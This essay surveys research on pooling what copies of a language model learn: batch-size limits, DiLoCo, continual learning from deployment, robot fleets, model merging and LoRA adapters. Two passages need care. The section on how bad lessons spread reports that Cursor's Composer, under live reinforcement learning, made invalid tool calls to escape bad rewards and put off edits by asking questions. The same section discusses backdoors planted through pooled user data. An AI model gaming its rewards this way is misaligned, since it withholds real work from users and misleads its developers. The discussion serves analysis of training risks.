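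The limit also seems to rise with the amount of training data. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) uses a formula from Zhang and colleagues, in which the critical batch size is 22.91 × D^0.47 tokens for a run on D tokens. With 100 times as much data, the critical batch is about 9 times as large, so the run still needs about 11 times as many updates. More copies can therefore process part of the extra data in parallel, but the rest makes the run longer.

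For 10.4 billion tokens, the formula gives about 1.2 million tokens per batch. *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026) tested batches of up to 2 million tokens on a run of that length and found that the largest raised the best achievable loss by no more than 0.004. This result and the OLMo results support the 2018 idea of a limit on batch size, but where the limit falls depends on the model, the training method and how much extra loss is acceptable.

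### Synchronising less often

Averaging after every update requires very fast connections between the machines. Federated averaging, which McMahan and colleagues introduced in 2017, reduces the traffic. Each participant, such as a phone, trains on its own data for a while and sends only the result to a server, which averages the results from all participants. In 2023 Douillard and colleagues adapted the idea to training language models across separate data centres, as DiLoCo (Distributed Low-Communication). *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (Charles, Teston and colleagues, 2025) tested how well DiLoCo works as models get larger.

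In DiLoCo, several replicas start with the same weights, and each makes a number of ordinary updates (30 in most of the study) on its own share of the data. The program then averages the changes in the replicas' weights since the start of the round and uses that average as a gradient for one "outer" update to the shared weights. This update uses momentum, so part of the previous outer updates carries over. All the replicas then load the new weights and start again. Each message still contains one number for every weight, but the replicas send a message every 30 updates instead of after every update.

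The table shows how the final loss compared with ordinary training on the same number of tokens.

| Parameters | 2 replicas | 4 replicas | 8 replicas |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| 550 million | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.7% |
| 2.4 billion | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |
| 10 billion | −0.2% | +0.3% | no figure |

The penalty grows with the number of replicas and shrinks as the model gets larger. A percentage of loss is hard to interpret, but it can be converted into compute using a formula Charles and colleagues fitted for how loss falls with model size. By that formula, a 10-billion-parameter model trained with four replicas is about as good as one trained in the ordinary way with 6% less compute. For the 2.4-billion-parameter model with eight replicas, the figure is about 20%.

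The improvements shown by the negative numbers come from the outer update, not from pooling, since DiLoCo with a single replica, which pools nothing, also beat ordinary training at every size. With 10 billion parameters, one and two replicas both reached a loss of 2.086, and four reached 2.096, so splitting the data at best left the loss unchanged.

Synchronising even less often raises the loss further, though this effect is smaller in larger models. It also requires much less communication. In a simulation of a 10-billion-parameter model, ordinary training needed a connection of about 105 gigabits per second to keep the chips computing half the time, while synchronising every 300 updates needed half a gigabit per second. In the actual 4-billion and 10-billion-parameter runs, DiLoCo cut total communication by a factor of more than 100, and the losses were within 0.3% of ordinary training.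 The number of bits exchanged is therefore a poor measure of how much the models learned.

These results also partly answer the question about ten copies that each spend an hour on a different subject. Four replicas that each processed a quarter of the text produced a model almost as good as one that processed all of it. However, the study drew every replica's text from one common dataset and didn't divide it by subject. Giving one replica all the text about trucks and another all the text about baking would have made their weights diverge more between synchronisations.

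### 2,500 years of learning in a day

Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, used Hinton's argument in his 2023 forecast *What will GPT-2030 look like?* He predicted that copies of a language model in 2030 would be able to do 2,500 "human-equivalent years of learning" in one day.

He based this on an estimate that about a million copies could learn in parallel at human speed, which he reached in two ways. First, he expected the training run to use enough compute for 1.8 million years of work at human speed. If training took less than 1.2 years, the same chips could run about 1.5 million copies. Second, he guessed that ChatGPT's roughly 13 million daily active users in January 2023 received about 50,000 person-days of text each day. A service with twenty times the use would produce a million person-days each day. A million days is about 2,700 years, which he rounded down.

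This figure counts experience by multiplying the number of copies by the length of a day. It doesn't measure how much each copy learns in that time. Steinhardt did consider whether a model could use so much data in parallel, noting that batches in the millions were routine and that the loss of efficiency should be small below the critical batch size.

But a million copies would reach that limit quickly. Steinhardt puts human thought at 380 words a minute, or about 8 tokens a second. At that rate, a million copies would produce 17 million tokens every two seconds. If the critical batch size were 17 million tokens, as the OLMo measurements suggest, and the copies updated every twenty seconds, each batch would be ten times the critical size. The model would then learn about as much from the 2,500 years of experience as from 230 years with very small batches. The 230 is only an illustration,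 because the critical batch size might be far higher for a different model or skill, as it was for Dota. The forecast would still need a similar conversion from experience to learning.

Calling a chatbot's experience "human-equivalent" also assumes that it is as useful for learning as a person's. A person who studies for a year chooses what to study, goes back over mistakes and follows up whatever they didn't understand. A chatbot that learns from conversations gets whatever its users ask, and a lot of them ask similar things.

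### How much each lesson teaches

Ferenc Huszár, a machine-learning researcher at Cambridge, raised a more basic objection in May 2023. Learning in parallel helps little if each lesson teaches a model far less than it would teach a person. If a model learns a ten-thousandth as much, ten thousand copies together learn only as much as one person, or less if their lessons overlap.

The objection doesn't refute Hinton's claim about how much chatbots know. Someone who read at 380 words a minute for eight hours a day would get through about 2.7 billion tokens in thirty years. Language models were already training on around 10 trillion tokens a few years ago, nearly 4,000 times as many. Even if a model learned only a hundredth as much from each token, it would learn about 40 times as much as the reader, as long as the text wasn't too repetitive. It is much harder to infer that large-scale digital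 computation is "probably far better at acquiring knowledge than biological computation", as the abstract of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Geoff Hinton Public Lecture* does. The inference depends on whether "better" means learning more in total or learning more from the same experience.

Huszár's objection matters most for skills where experience is scarce. There are trillions of tokens of general text, but a single firm's accounts might fill a few million, and running more copies doesn't produce more.

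Since 2023, DiLoCo has made pooling practical over much slower connections, and the OLMo measurements have shown that language models can use larger batches than the noise scale implied. But in both studies, training runs on equal numbers of tokens reached nearly equal losses, so neither shows that a model now learns more from each token. Training efficiency has also kept improving, but that can happen without any gain in sample efficiency.

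## Learning on the job from many deployed copies

DiLoCo's replicas learned from text collected before training began. Deployed copies encounter information that no existing dataset contains, such as one client's odd way of recording refunds. Most of this experience currently goes to waste. According to Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, roughly 30% to 50% of an AI company's compute goes to inference, which does little to improve the model.

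In the proposed alternative, instances work in many different jobs, and the company collects records of what they did and how it turned out. The company uses these records to update the shared weights, gives the new weights to every instance, and repeats the process. Researchers call it continual learning when a model keeps learning from use like this.

Learning from deployed copies is most attractive for work that developers can't simulate. They can start a thousand attempts at a coding problem from identical copies of the same software, but they can't rerun a court case or an election, so a model would have to learn from the few that happen.

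### Patel's argument

In *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner* (Patel, 2025), published in June 2025, Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, argues that this cycle could produce very rapid gains. He says language models lack an employee's ability to get better with practice. A model can pick up an editor's preferences during a session, but it loses them when the session ends. If developers solved this problem and deployed copies of one model across the economy, each learning its job as well as a person would, the copies could combine what they learned. The model would in effect be learning every job at once. Patel thinks it "might functionally become a superintelligence quite rapidly", even without further algorithmic progress.

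The argument depends on the word "further", because getting even one copy to learn on the job like a person would take algorithmic progress. Patel gave even odds that this would happen by 2032. Until it does, Huszár's objection also applies to deployed copies.

Six months later, Patel (2025) added some qualifications in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*. He writes that the first thousand copies working as consultants might each learn a great deal, but the next thousand would learn less. He doubts that the millionth would see anything important that the other 999,999 had missed, and suspects that the gains will follow a power law in the number of instances. If, for example, each tenfold increase in copies halved the number of errors, going from a thousand copies to a million would provide a thousand times as much experience but cut errors only by a factor of eight.

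Rare problems are a partial exception. If a problem comes up once in a thousand years of an accountant's work, most accountants never see it. A million copies would see it about a thousand times a year, so they would have many chances to learn the solution and use it. They would handle such cases better than any human accountant, even if their everyday work hardly improved.

Patel also doubted that the first company to make progress on continual learning would pull far ahead. He expected early versions to be weak and competitors to copy them quickly, with human-level continual learning taking another 5 to 10 years. A later Dwarkesh Podcast essay, *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, puts more weight on the advantages of being ahead, because the best model would attract more users with harder work, and their feedback would improve it further. Both views are plausible, but neither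 rests on measurements of how much a company gains from deployment.

### Getting a lesson into the weights

Dwarkesh Podcast describes how the cycle might work at the end of 2027. An AI works alongside someone for a week. If that person approves the result, the developer trains the model to make the same predictions without the week's context that it made with that context. This could teach the model the week's useful lessons without making it memorise a transcript.

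Training on one job can also damage skills that the model needs for another. Search Engine Journal's *Google’s Next Update Won’t Touch The Index, And Nobody Will Announce It* describes a way to prevent this that Ali Behrouz and Vahab Mirrokni of Google Research have tested. Their model alternates between a "wake" phase, when it takes in information, and a "sleep" phase, when it moves that information into previously unused weights and practises on examples it generated. After learning to translate several unfamiliar languages one after another, it had lost almost none of its ability in the earlier ones, whereas ordinary fine-tuning caused forgetting. This research covers one model and doesn't address how to combine the experience of thousands of copies.

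### A coding assistant that retrains every five hours

Some companies already run a limited version of the cycle. Cursor, which makes AI coding software, retrains its Composer model on live use, as Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (March 2026). In each round, Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' interactions with the current version and converts users' reactions into rewards. It then adjusts all the weights by reinforcement learning, tests the new version and releases it if the tests show no serious decline. A round takes about five hours, so users can get several new versions a day.

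Cursor compared versions by giving them to different users. Composer's edits survived in users' code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and the delay before a response fell by 10.3%.

These gains are modest for the amount of experience involved. Cursor collects billions of tokens in every round, and someone reading 380 words a minute for eight hours a day would need about thirty years to read 2.7 billion. The comparison is a little unfair, because Composer was already a capable programmer and most of those tokens contain no feedback. Jackson and colleagues say that the feedback is noisy and that they need large batches to see any progress, whereas a human programmer can change their habits after one complaint.

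### Robot fleets

Robots make it easier to see what extra copies contribute, because researchers can count how often each one succeeds. In *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), up to 96 two-armed robots practised with one shared model. In one task, a robot puts a phone, its case, a charger, a cable and a manual into a box and closes the lid, which takes two or three minutes. Human demonstrations and corrections had already brought the model's success rate to 79.2%.

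The 96 robots then practised for about seven hours and completed 9,834 attempts. A central program trained the model on their experience and sent new weights to the fleet every 500 training steps. Afterwards, the model succeeded in 98.3% of 120 trials on two robots that hadn't taken part in the practice.

Smaller fleets did worse. Sixteen robots raised the success rate to 86.7%, but with eight it fell below the starting level, possibly because they didn't collect a wide enough variety of successes. Every robot practised for the same length of time, so the larger fleets also had more total experience. Sixteen robots might have done as well as 96 if they had practised for six times as long. Using many robots could still help in ways that extra time on one robot doesn't. In an earlier stage of training, data from a single robot sometimes made the model worse, perhaps because the model learned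 the peculiarities of that robot's surroundings and its human operator.

The method of choosing what to learn from also mattered. Whenever a robot failed, the program took about three seconds of its experience from shortly before the end of the attempt. It searched the whole fleet's successful attempts for similar moments and trained more heavily on what the robots had done in them. When the researchers turned this search off and trained evenly on the pooled successes of 16 robots, the success rate fell from the model's initial 79.2% to 64.2%.

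The system worked well even when robots broke down or ran at different speeds. A fault occurred somewhere in the 96-robot fleet every 22 minutes on average, but the fleet lost only 1.3% of its working time because the other robots carried on. The researchers estimate that if every update had waited for every robot to finish an attempt, the fleet would have collected only a third as much experience. People still had to judge whether each attempt had succeeded and put the objects back afterwards, so a larger fleet needs more human work.

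Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning while Deploying*, came closer to the proposed cycle by having robots do different jobs. Sixteen robots shared one model. Four of them restocked shelves and fridges, and groups of three brewed tea, made fruit juice, mixed cocktails or packed shoes. Over four hours they gathered about 60 robot-hours of experience, and the central program sent them new weights every 50 training steps. Across eight tasks, the average score rose from 0.88 to 0.95. (A version trained only on human demonstrations had scored 0.76, but the improvement from there to 0.88 came from data recorded before the live run.)

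None of the eight scores fell, although two were already perfect. This is encouraging for combining what ten copies learn about different subjects, but it is an easier test because the model had already trained on all eight tasks and kept training on the old data alongside the new. People also took over when the robots needed correcting, and those corrections went into the training data.

### How a bad lesson spreads

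Cursor's live training also taught Composer some bad habits. Composer calls tools to read files or run commands. The training program originally discarded any example with an invalid call, so Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, to avoid a bad reward. It also learned to put off risky edits by asking the user questions, because the reward system didn't penalise it for code it hadn't written. If this had continued, Composer would have edited code far less often. Cursor's engineers found both problems and changed the rewards.

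Such habits reach every copy that uses the weights, just as a misunderstood tax rule does. Deliberate sabotage would spread the same way. Dwarkesh Podcast asks how a company that pools its users' data could stop a user from planting a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only after a particular trigger. One corrupted source could affect customers who never had contact with it.

Averaging over many users gives some protection. If one user rewards bad accounting and thousands of others reward good accounting, the model should still learn good accounting. Averaging gives less protection against a backdoor, because honest users are unlikely to encounter the trigger and so provide no examples of the right response. Tests before each release can also miss behaviour that appears only in unusual circumstances, and frequent releases leave less time for testing. The company can go back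 to an earlier set of weights once it discovers the problem, but then loses whatever the model has since learned from honest users.

Patel points out that most current methods for making models behave safely were designed for weights that stay fixed after release. He proposes that regulators inspect AI companies every month or quarter, because a single check before release means little if the model changes every day.

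### Skills for everyone and knowledge of one firm

Cursor's Composer model can learn from its millions of interactions because users largely want the same thing from it. Cursor's other model, Tab, suggests edits as people type and learns from more than 400 million requests a day to predict which suggestions they will accept. According to the Dwarkesh Podcast, every successful product that learns from live use has had to learn the same thing across millions of users.

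Patel agrees that it makes sense to teach a model to use a web browser once, for everybody, but he thinks people underestimate how much of a job depends on the particular workplace. He recalls a biologist who had been looking at slides to decide whether each dot was a macrophage, a type of immune cell. An AI researcher replied that image classification was a standard problem and that training a model for it would be easy. Patel answers that each laboratory prepares its slides in its own way, and that it isn't worth building a new training process for every such task in every laboratory, whereas a human assistant learns the task from a few comments.

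The difference matters because the work of learning something is spread over all the copies that need it. If 10,000 AI accountants need to know a tax rule, the work of learning it is spread over all of them, while the work of learning how one firm handles refunds might be spread over only the fifty at that firm. The model also has to learn the firm's practices from little data, because the AI company can't pool experience from other firms to make up for poor sample efficiency, as it can with general skills.

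Copying can still help indirectly, because settling into a new workplace is a general skill. A model that has worked at thousands of firms might learn the next one's practices faster. Models could also make more use of the data a firm does have. EfficientZero, a game-playing program, would probably beat a human beginner at an Atari game if each had played for two hours, partly because it plays dozens of simulated games for every step in the real one. Dwarkesh Podcast suggests that future models could rehearse their work in the same way, but calls this speculative because a workplace is much harder to simulate than a game.

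The firm could also keep its information in the model's context instead of training the model on it. This works for small amounts, but the memory needed grows with every token. For Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta, each token takes 320 kilobytes, so a million tokens would take 320 gigabytes, more than twice as much as the model's weights.

### Who will share the data

The cycle can't run if firms refuse to let anyone train on their work. Davidson considers this problem in Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (September 2026). He imagines the period after a software intelligence explosion, when he expects AI to need no more data than a person does to learn a job. If the whole world cooperated, 1,000 people in each job could record their screens and wear head cameras, which would give AI about 300 years of experience of every job within four months.

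Recording 1,000 people for four months does add up to 333 years, but no one's recording would cover a full financial year, and many of the recorded decisions would not yet have succeeded or failed. Recording more people for four months wouldn't fix this. Davidson himself says that skills specific to one role would take longer to learn, because AI would have to shadow the only person who does that job, as an apprentice would.

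Davidson is more uncertain about whether firms would refuse to share their data. A firm's private data may be its main advantage over its competitors, and it would lose that advantage if they could use an AI trained on the data. AI companies currently win business customers by promising never to train on their data. Davidson has two replies. The AI company could pay the firm more for the data than the firm expected to earn from it, because the trained AI would be valuable across the whole economy. Or the two could agree that an AI trained on the firm's data will work only for that firm. He finds the second reply more convincing, but acknowledges that learning would then be slower than if many firms pooled their data.

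Even exclusive deals could fail, because firms may not trust the AI company to keep its word and employees may resist training their replacements. Davidson expects competition to overcome most of these obstacles, since firms without AI would struggle once a rival had adopted it. He guesses that in competitive industries AI would automate most work within a year of the software intelligence explosion. According to the Dwarkesh Podcast, AI companies are likely to add to the pressure by giving discounts to customers who allow training and withholding their best models from those who don't.

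Competition gives a firm a reason to use AI, but not to share with rivals what its AI learns. This matters less for Davidson's forecast than for Patel's. If AI can learn a job from as little data as a person, exclusive deals would be enough to automate each firm separately. But a single model could learn every job only if firms pooled their data.

### A separate set of weights for each customer

If the data stays within each firm, the AI company may have to keep a different set of weights for every customer. This is expensive because a chip has to read weights from memory to generate a token, and for a single user the reading takes much longer than the arithmetic. The chip can do the arithmetic for many users after reading the weights once, but only if they all use the same weights.

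Dwarkesh Podcast roughly estimates that a set of weights for DeepSeek V3, a large open model, runs efficiently only when it generates more than 2,400 sequences of text at once. A lone user with their own weights might need at least 100 times as much compute for the same work. A large company with thousands of employees and AI agents could generate enough text at once to run its own weights efficiently, but a small accountancy firm probably couldn't.

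The formula T/N + R treats R, the compute for running a copy, as something copies can't share, but identical copies share part of it when they run together. In the earlier example, a company's chips could run a million copies of one model. If every copy had its own weights and ran alone, a hundredfold loss of efficiency would reduce that to 10,000.

The penalty applies only if a firm's knowledge requires changing all the weights. A developer might be able to store that knowledge in an adapter, a small set of extra weights that modifies the shared model for one customer. Thousands of customers could then use the same main weights at once, each with their own adapter. It is uncertain whether an adapter can hold everything an employee learns in months on the job.

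Separate weights have some advantages. Sabotage by one customer would stay in that customer's version, and models with different experience might be better at catching each other's mistakes. Separate weights would also make it harder for customers to leave, because changing AI provider would be like replacing an experienced employee with a new one.

Patel acknowledges that combining many customers' separately updated weights into one model may be harder than updating one customer's weights, but he expects developers to manage it eventually. The digital agents Hinton describes avoid this difficulty by sharing their weight changes throughout training, but models that have spent months at different firms have not done this.

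## Merging separately trained models and sharing fine-tunes

Suppose an AI company has trained one copy of its model on a tax firm's work and another on a payroll firm's work, without exchanging updates between them. Each copy is now a fine-tune, a model trained further for a particular task. The company wants one model with both skills. It could train a fresh copy on both firms' data, but that takes more compute, and the firms may refuse to share their data.

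The company could instead merge the two fine-tunes. This takes no further training, as Song and Zheng explain in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026). The merged model is the same size as each original, so it costs no more to run. Running nine fine-tunes side by side and combining their answers would cost nine times as much. The company can also use the same merged weights for all customers, which is more efficient than running a separate set for each.

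### Adding up the weight changes

Let θ0 stand for the weights of the starting model and θi for the weights of fine-tune number i. The difference θi − θ0 is the change that fine-tuning made to each weight. To merge the fine-tunes, a developer adds up their changes, multiplies the total by a scaling factor λ, and adds the result to the starting weights:

θ = θ0 + λ Σ(θi − θ0)

With n fine-tunes and λ = 1/n, this gives the plain average of their weights. The table shows a merge of two skills in a model with three weights.

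| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.50 | 0.20 | −0.30 |
| Tax fine-tune | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.10 |
| Payroll fine-tune | 0.50 | 0.35 | −0.45 |
| Change for tax | +0.10 | 0 | +0.20 |
| Change for payroll | 0 | +0.15 | −0.15 |
| Merged, λ = 1 | 0.60 | 0.35 | −0.25 |
| Merged, λ = 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.275 | −0.275 |

With λ = 1, the first two weights merge without conflict because only one skill changed each of them. The third weight shows interference. It went up for tax and down for payroll, so the two changes mostly cancel, and the merged value of −0.25 is far from both −0.10 and −0.45. Reducing λ to 0.5 keeps the model closer to its starting point but also halves the two changes that didn't conflict. In a real network, changes to different weights can also interfere, because each layer works on the output of the one before.

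The early methods averaged weights. In 2018 Izmailov and colleagues averaged the weights from several points in a single training run, and in 2022 Wortsman and colleagues averaged the weights of separate fine-tunes of one model. Task arithmetic, from Ilharco and colleagues, uses the changes in the formula above, so a developer can give each skill its own coefficient or subtract a change to remove a behaviour.

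Yadav and colleagues introduced TIES in 2023 to reduce interference. It first discards the smallest changes in each fine-tune, which may be noise. For each weight, it then picks the direction with the larger total change and ignores changes in the other direction. In the example, TIES would keep the +0.20 and drop the −0.15. The tax skill would stay intact, but the payroll skill would lose a change it may need.

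### Why the fine-tunes need a common starting model

The formula assumes that weight 3 does the same job in both models. This is usually true of two fine-tunes of one model, but not of models trained from different random starting weights.

Two networks with two neurons each can work equally well with their neurons in opposite orders. Suppose the first neuron responds to dates and the second to amounts of money in one network, and the reverse is true in the other. If a developer averages the networks, each neuron responds half to dates and half to amounts, so the averaged network can't tell the two apart. A layer of ten neurons has 3.6 million possible orderings, so two networks are very unlikely to match by chance.

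Fine-tuning normally changes a model only slightly, and its neurons keep the same functions. *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* (Hitit, Girrbach and Akata, 2025) summarises earlier findings that developers can average models that share part of their training history with negligible loss of performance. If the models had different starting points, developers first have to match up their neurons.

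Moving the weights too far from the starting model also seems to be harmful. Hitit and colleagues tested six merging methods, and two of them, TSV-Merge and Iso-C, moved the weights much further than the others. When these two methods merged twelve fine-tunes, average accuracy was 2.4 and 5.4 percentage points lower than the starting model's.

Models trained from the same base model don't always merge well. He, Zeng and colleagues (2025) point out in *MergeBench* that merging CodeLlama and Llama-2-Chat makes performance much worse, even though both come from Meta's Llama 2. They attribute failures of this kind to differences in design and in how models divide text into tokens.

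The need for a common starting model limits how long a shared skill remains useful. If the company replaces its main model with one trained from scratch, it can't directly add last year's weight changes for tax work to the new model. The need for a common start also casts doubt on merging copies that have learned on the job for months, since most merging experiments use fairly short fine-tunes.

### Each extra model adds less

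Wang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Model Merging Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, measured how the benefit changes as the number of merged models grows. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on nine subjects: five branches of mathematics, three sciences and coding. They then made 10,866 merges of different subsets and measured the loss on text from each subject. On average, the loss followed the formula

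L(k) = L∞ + A/(k + b)

where k is the number of fine-tunes in the merge, L∞ is the floor that the loss approaches as k grows, A sets how far above the floor it starts, and b is a small correction. If b is zero, adding a second fine-tune lowers the loss by A/2, while adding a tenth lowers it by A/90, or 45 times less.

In the experiments, merging five fine-tunes achieved 85% of the improvement from merging all nine, and merging six achieved 90%. For the 32-billion-parameter model, the average loss fell from 0.493 with one fine-tune to 0.430 with nine. Gains also shrank in a test with sixteen subjects on a smaller model, where going from two fine-tunes to four lowered the loss by 0.044, but going from fourteen to sixteen lowered it by only 0.007. The merging method made little difference, and by about eight fine-tunes the four methods tested were within roughly 2% of one another.

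The mathematics behind the formula helps to explain what merging does. Each fine-tune's weight change consists of an average change, common to the whole group, and a deviation particular to that fine-tune. Averaging k changes preserves the common part and divides the variance of the deviations by k. Near the average, random deviations raise the expected loss in proportion to their variance, so the extra loss also shrinks as 1/k. In symbols,

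A = ½c² Tr(HΣ)

where c is the sum of the coefficients on the changes, H describes how sharply the loss curves, and Σ is the covariance of the changes. The derivation gives every fine-tune the same coefficient, c/k.

As the number of fine-tunes k grows, the merged model approaches the starting model plus the average change, rather than accumulating every skill at full strength. Averaging cancels noise, but it also cancels changes that one subject needs and the others don't. This is a problem for Patel's idea of a model that learns every job at once, at least if developers try to build it by averaging. Merging a thousand fine-tunes would produce a very reliable average change, but it would shrink the changes specific to each one to about a thousandth of their original size.

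### What happens to each skill

Wang and colleagues also used task arithmetic to merge five fine-tunes of Llama 3.1 8B, specialised in mathematics, coding, languages, safety and following instructions. The table compares the merged model with the five fine-tunes.

| Test | Average of the five | Best of the five | All five merged |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 37% | 84% | 68% |
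| Harder mathematics (MATH-500) | 18% | 47% | 27% |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 25% | 55% | 25% |
| Coding (HumanEval+) | 30% | 54% | 42% |
| Coding (MBPP+) | 48% | 56% | 57% |
| Refusing harmful requests (HarmBench) | 48% | 82% | 43% |

Across the whole set of tests, the merge of five specialist models averaged 47% accuracy, compared with 41% for individual specialists. But on five of these six tests it did much worse than the best specialist, and on two it was no better than the average of the five. A company that used merging to pass on one model's skill in mathematics would lose much of that skill.

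The result also depends on which skills are merged. The fine-tune that was best at refusing harmful requests refused 82% of them alone, 86% when merged with the best coding fine-tune, and only 54% when merged with the best math fine-tune. In the tests on nine subjects, fine-tunes on related subjects tended to help each other, and those on distant subjects could do harm. In the 32-billion-parameter model, adding a biology fine-tune lowered the loss on chemistry by 0.076, while adding an algebra fine-tune raised the loss on physics by 0.026.

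The type of training may also matter. *Enough is as good as a feast*, a 2026 analysis of merging, argues that reinforcement learning reduces conflicts between tasks. It notes that almost all earlier explanations of merging covered only supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from examples of good answers. Developers now use a lot of reinforcement learning, so the older results may understate how well merging works for current models.

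Hitit and colleagues merged fine-tunes that other people had published online, which is a less tidy case. They collected twelve fine-tunes for each of four Llama and Qwen models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The set for the smallest Llama included mathematics models, safety models and, judging by its name, a model for evaluating offers on the television programme *Shark Tank*. They tested the merged models on sixteen benchmarks of general knowledge and reasoning.

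Most of the fine-tunes had made their starting model slightly worse on these benchmarks, by 1.1 points on average. Merging two by task arithmetic brought accuracy back to about the starting level. Merging four raised it to 0.5 points above that level, merging six to 0.7 points, and merging twelve to 1.0 point. For three of the four starting models, the merge of twelve also beat the best single fine-tune. TIES, despite its extra steps to avoid interference, gained only 0.1 points with twelve.

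A gain of one point from twelve models is small. A likely explanation is that each fine-tune damaged the starting model's general abilities differently, and averaging cancelled much of that damage while keeping the few improvements they shared. The benchmarks don't measure whether the merged model could still evaluate *Shark Tank* offers well.

In a separate test, Hitit and colleagues merged fine-tunes for mathematics with fine-tunes for medicine. The merged model was nearly as good at each subject as a merge of that subject's fine-tunes alone, which suggests that clearly separate skills can share a model without much interference. Those single-subject merges may already have lost some of their specialists' skill, so this result is consistent with the large losses in the table.

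### Merging compared with joint training

The company's other option is to train one model on all the data. A study by He and colleagues compared this joint training with merging, using five skills, eight merging methods and eight starting models of 2 to 9 billion parameters. Joint training gave better results on the five skills when the tasks didn't conflict and had similar amounts of data. Merging preserved more of the starting model's general knowledge and often did better than joint training outside the five skills.

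*What Matters for Model Merging at Scale?* (2024) describes a similar advantage in experiments with up to eight fine-tunes and models of up to 64 billion parameters. On tasks outside the training data, merges of strong starting models improved with each added fine-tune and eventually outperformed a jointly trained model. Wang and colleagues report that their merges came close to joint training in loss.

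These comparisons favour merging for a company that wants a broadly capable model, but less strongly for one that wants to transfer particular skills, since joint training tends to work better for that. Merging also improves performance on new tasks, which may come from the same averaging that weakens the specialized skills.

Training the model further after the merge can repair some of the loss. *Command A* (2025) describes how Cohere, which sells language models to businesses, merged models twice to build one with 111 billion parameters. Cohere first trained six specialists from one instruction-following model, one each for coding, safety, mathematics, languages, long documents and answering questions from retrieved text. It merged these and trained six new specialists from the result by reinforcement learning. It then merged the new six and trained the merged model further to improve its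 writing style.

Merging the models halfway gave the second group of specialists a common starting model. The method falls between a single merge at the end and the frequent averaging that keeps copies close throughout training. Cohere says it worked this way so that each team could choose the data and training method that suited its subject, the teams could work in parallel, and the company could adjust the balance between skills after training by changing the merging coefficients.

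Command A shows that merging is good enough for a commercial product. Its final scores don't measure how much merging reduced quality, because later training also affected those scores. Hitit and colleagues cite Command A and MergeBench as evidence that merged models can keep much of their specialists' performance without surpassing it.

### Adapters

Even without merging, the company can share a fine-tune by copying it. A full copy of a 70-billion-parameter model takes about 140 gigabytes, which is a lot to send and store for every new skill. LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a method from Hu and colleagues, stores the change fine-tuning makes to the model in a much smaller file called an adapter.

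Neural networks keep their weights in large tables of numbers, or matrices. Suppose one matrix, W, has 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns, which makes about 67 million weights. LoRA leaves W as it is and learns two thin matrices: B, with 8,192 rows and r columns, and A, with r rows and 8,192 columns. Their product has the same shape as W, so the adapted matrix is

W + BA

If r is 16, A and B together contain 262,144 numbers, 1/256 as many as W. At that ratio, an adapter for the whole model would take about half a gigabyte.

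The file is small because the change BA can adjust the matrix's output in at most r independent directions, however many weights it alters. This may be enough for a writing style or a narrow task. A larger r allows changes in more directions but makes the file bigger.

To give the skill to every instance, the company sends the adapter to each server that already holds the main weights. With a thousand servers, it would send roughly 550 gigabytes in total instead of 140,000. For each input x, a server can calculate Wx and add B(Ax), which takes little extra computation, or it can add BA to W permanently. The skill then takes no extra computation, but everyone who uses those weights gets it.

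Combining several adapters in one model is harder. The safe way is to add the products, B1A1 + B2A2. It might seem simpler to add the Bs together and the As together, but this gives

(B1 + B2)(A1 + A2) = B1A1 + B2A2 + B1A2 + B2A1

The last two terms combine half of one skill with half of the other, and neither adapter's training produced them. Adding the products avoids these terms, but the combined adapter needs an r of up to 32. With a hundred skills, r could reach 1,600, and the file would be about 40% as large as the model. A developer can compress it by discarding detail from each skill.

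Interference also remains a problem, because the changes end up in the same matrix. *Why Do More Experts Fail?* (2025) studies merges of LoRA fine-tunes and concludes that each added fine-tune helps less because the changes fill up the useful part of the weight space. It derives a threshold beyond which adding more fine-tunes isn't worthwhile, and proposes a way to spread out the changes that leaves room for further gains. The analysis covers only adapters, so it may not apply to full fine-tunes.

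The company can avoid interference by keeping the adapters separate and choosing one for each request. Every instance can then use the tax skill exactly as the original fine-tuning produced it. But when a question involves both tax and payroll, the model can use only one adapter at a time. Merging is meant to produce one model that can use both skills together.

### Compute and data

Merging takes very little compute. Wang and colleagues needed about 1.2 GPU-hours to merge nine fine-tunes by task arithmetic at all seven model sizes, and the 72-billion-parameter merge took 45 minutes of that. Methods that try many coefficients and test each result take longer, and He and colleagues found that they require significant compute for large models.

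These figures exclude the compute used to train the fine-tunes. The nine specialists were trained on about 236,000 examples in total, with each making two passes over its own share. A single model trained on all the examples would also make two passes over them. If each skill takes F FLOP to learn, either approach takes about 9F. A company that starts with none of the nine skills therefore saves almost no compute by merging.

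Merging saves training when the nine fine-tunes already exist, because joint training would take another 9F and merging takes almost nothing. If the company later wants a tenth skill, it can train one more specialist and merge again, which takes about F instead of the 10F needed to retrain on all ten. It could also train its existing model on the tenth skill alone for F, but the model might forget some of the other nine.

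Even this saving applies to only a small part of a model's total training. Each of the 236,000 examples had at most 16,384 tokens, so two passes came to no more than 7.7 billion tokens. That is less than a thousandth of the roughly 10 trillion used in large training runs a few years ago. Merging can't reduce the compute needed for that initial training, because every fine-tune in a merge has to come from the same starting model. Later training makes up a larger share of the total for models that go through a lot of reinforcement learning.

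For the tax and payroll firms, access to data may matter more than compute. Each firm can let the company train on its records separately, and the company can merge the results without combining the records. The separation isn't perfect, since a model can sometimes repeat parts of its training data. Many merging methods also need a little data. Of the methods He and colleagues tested, only plain averaging needed none. The others used either 1,000 examples from each training set or separate test data for choosing the coefficients.

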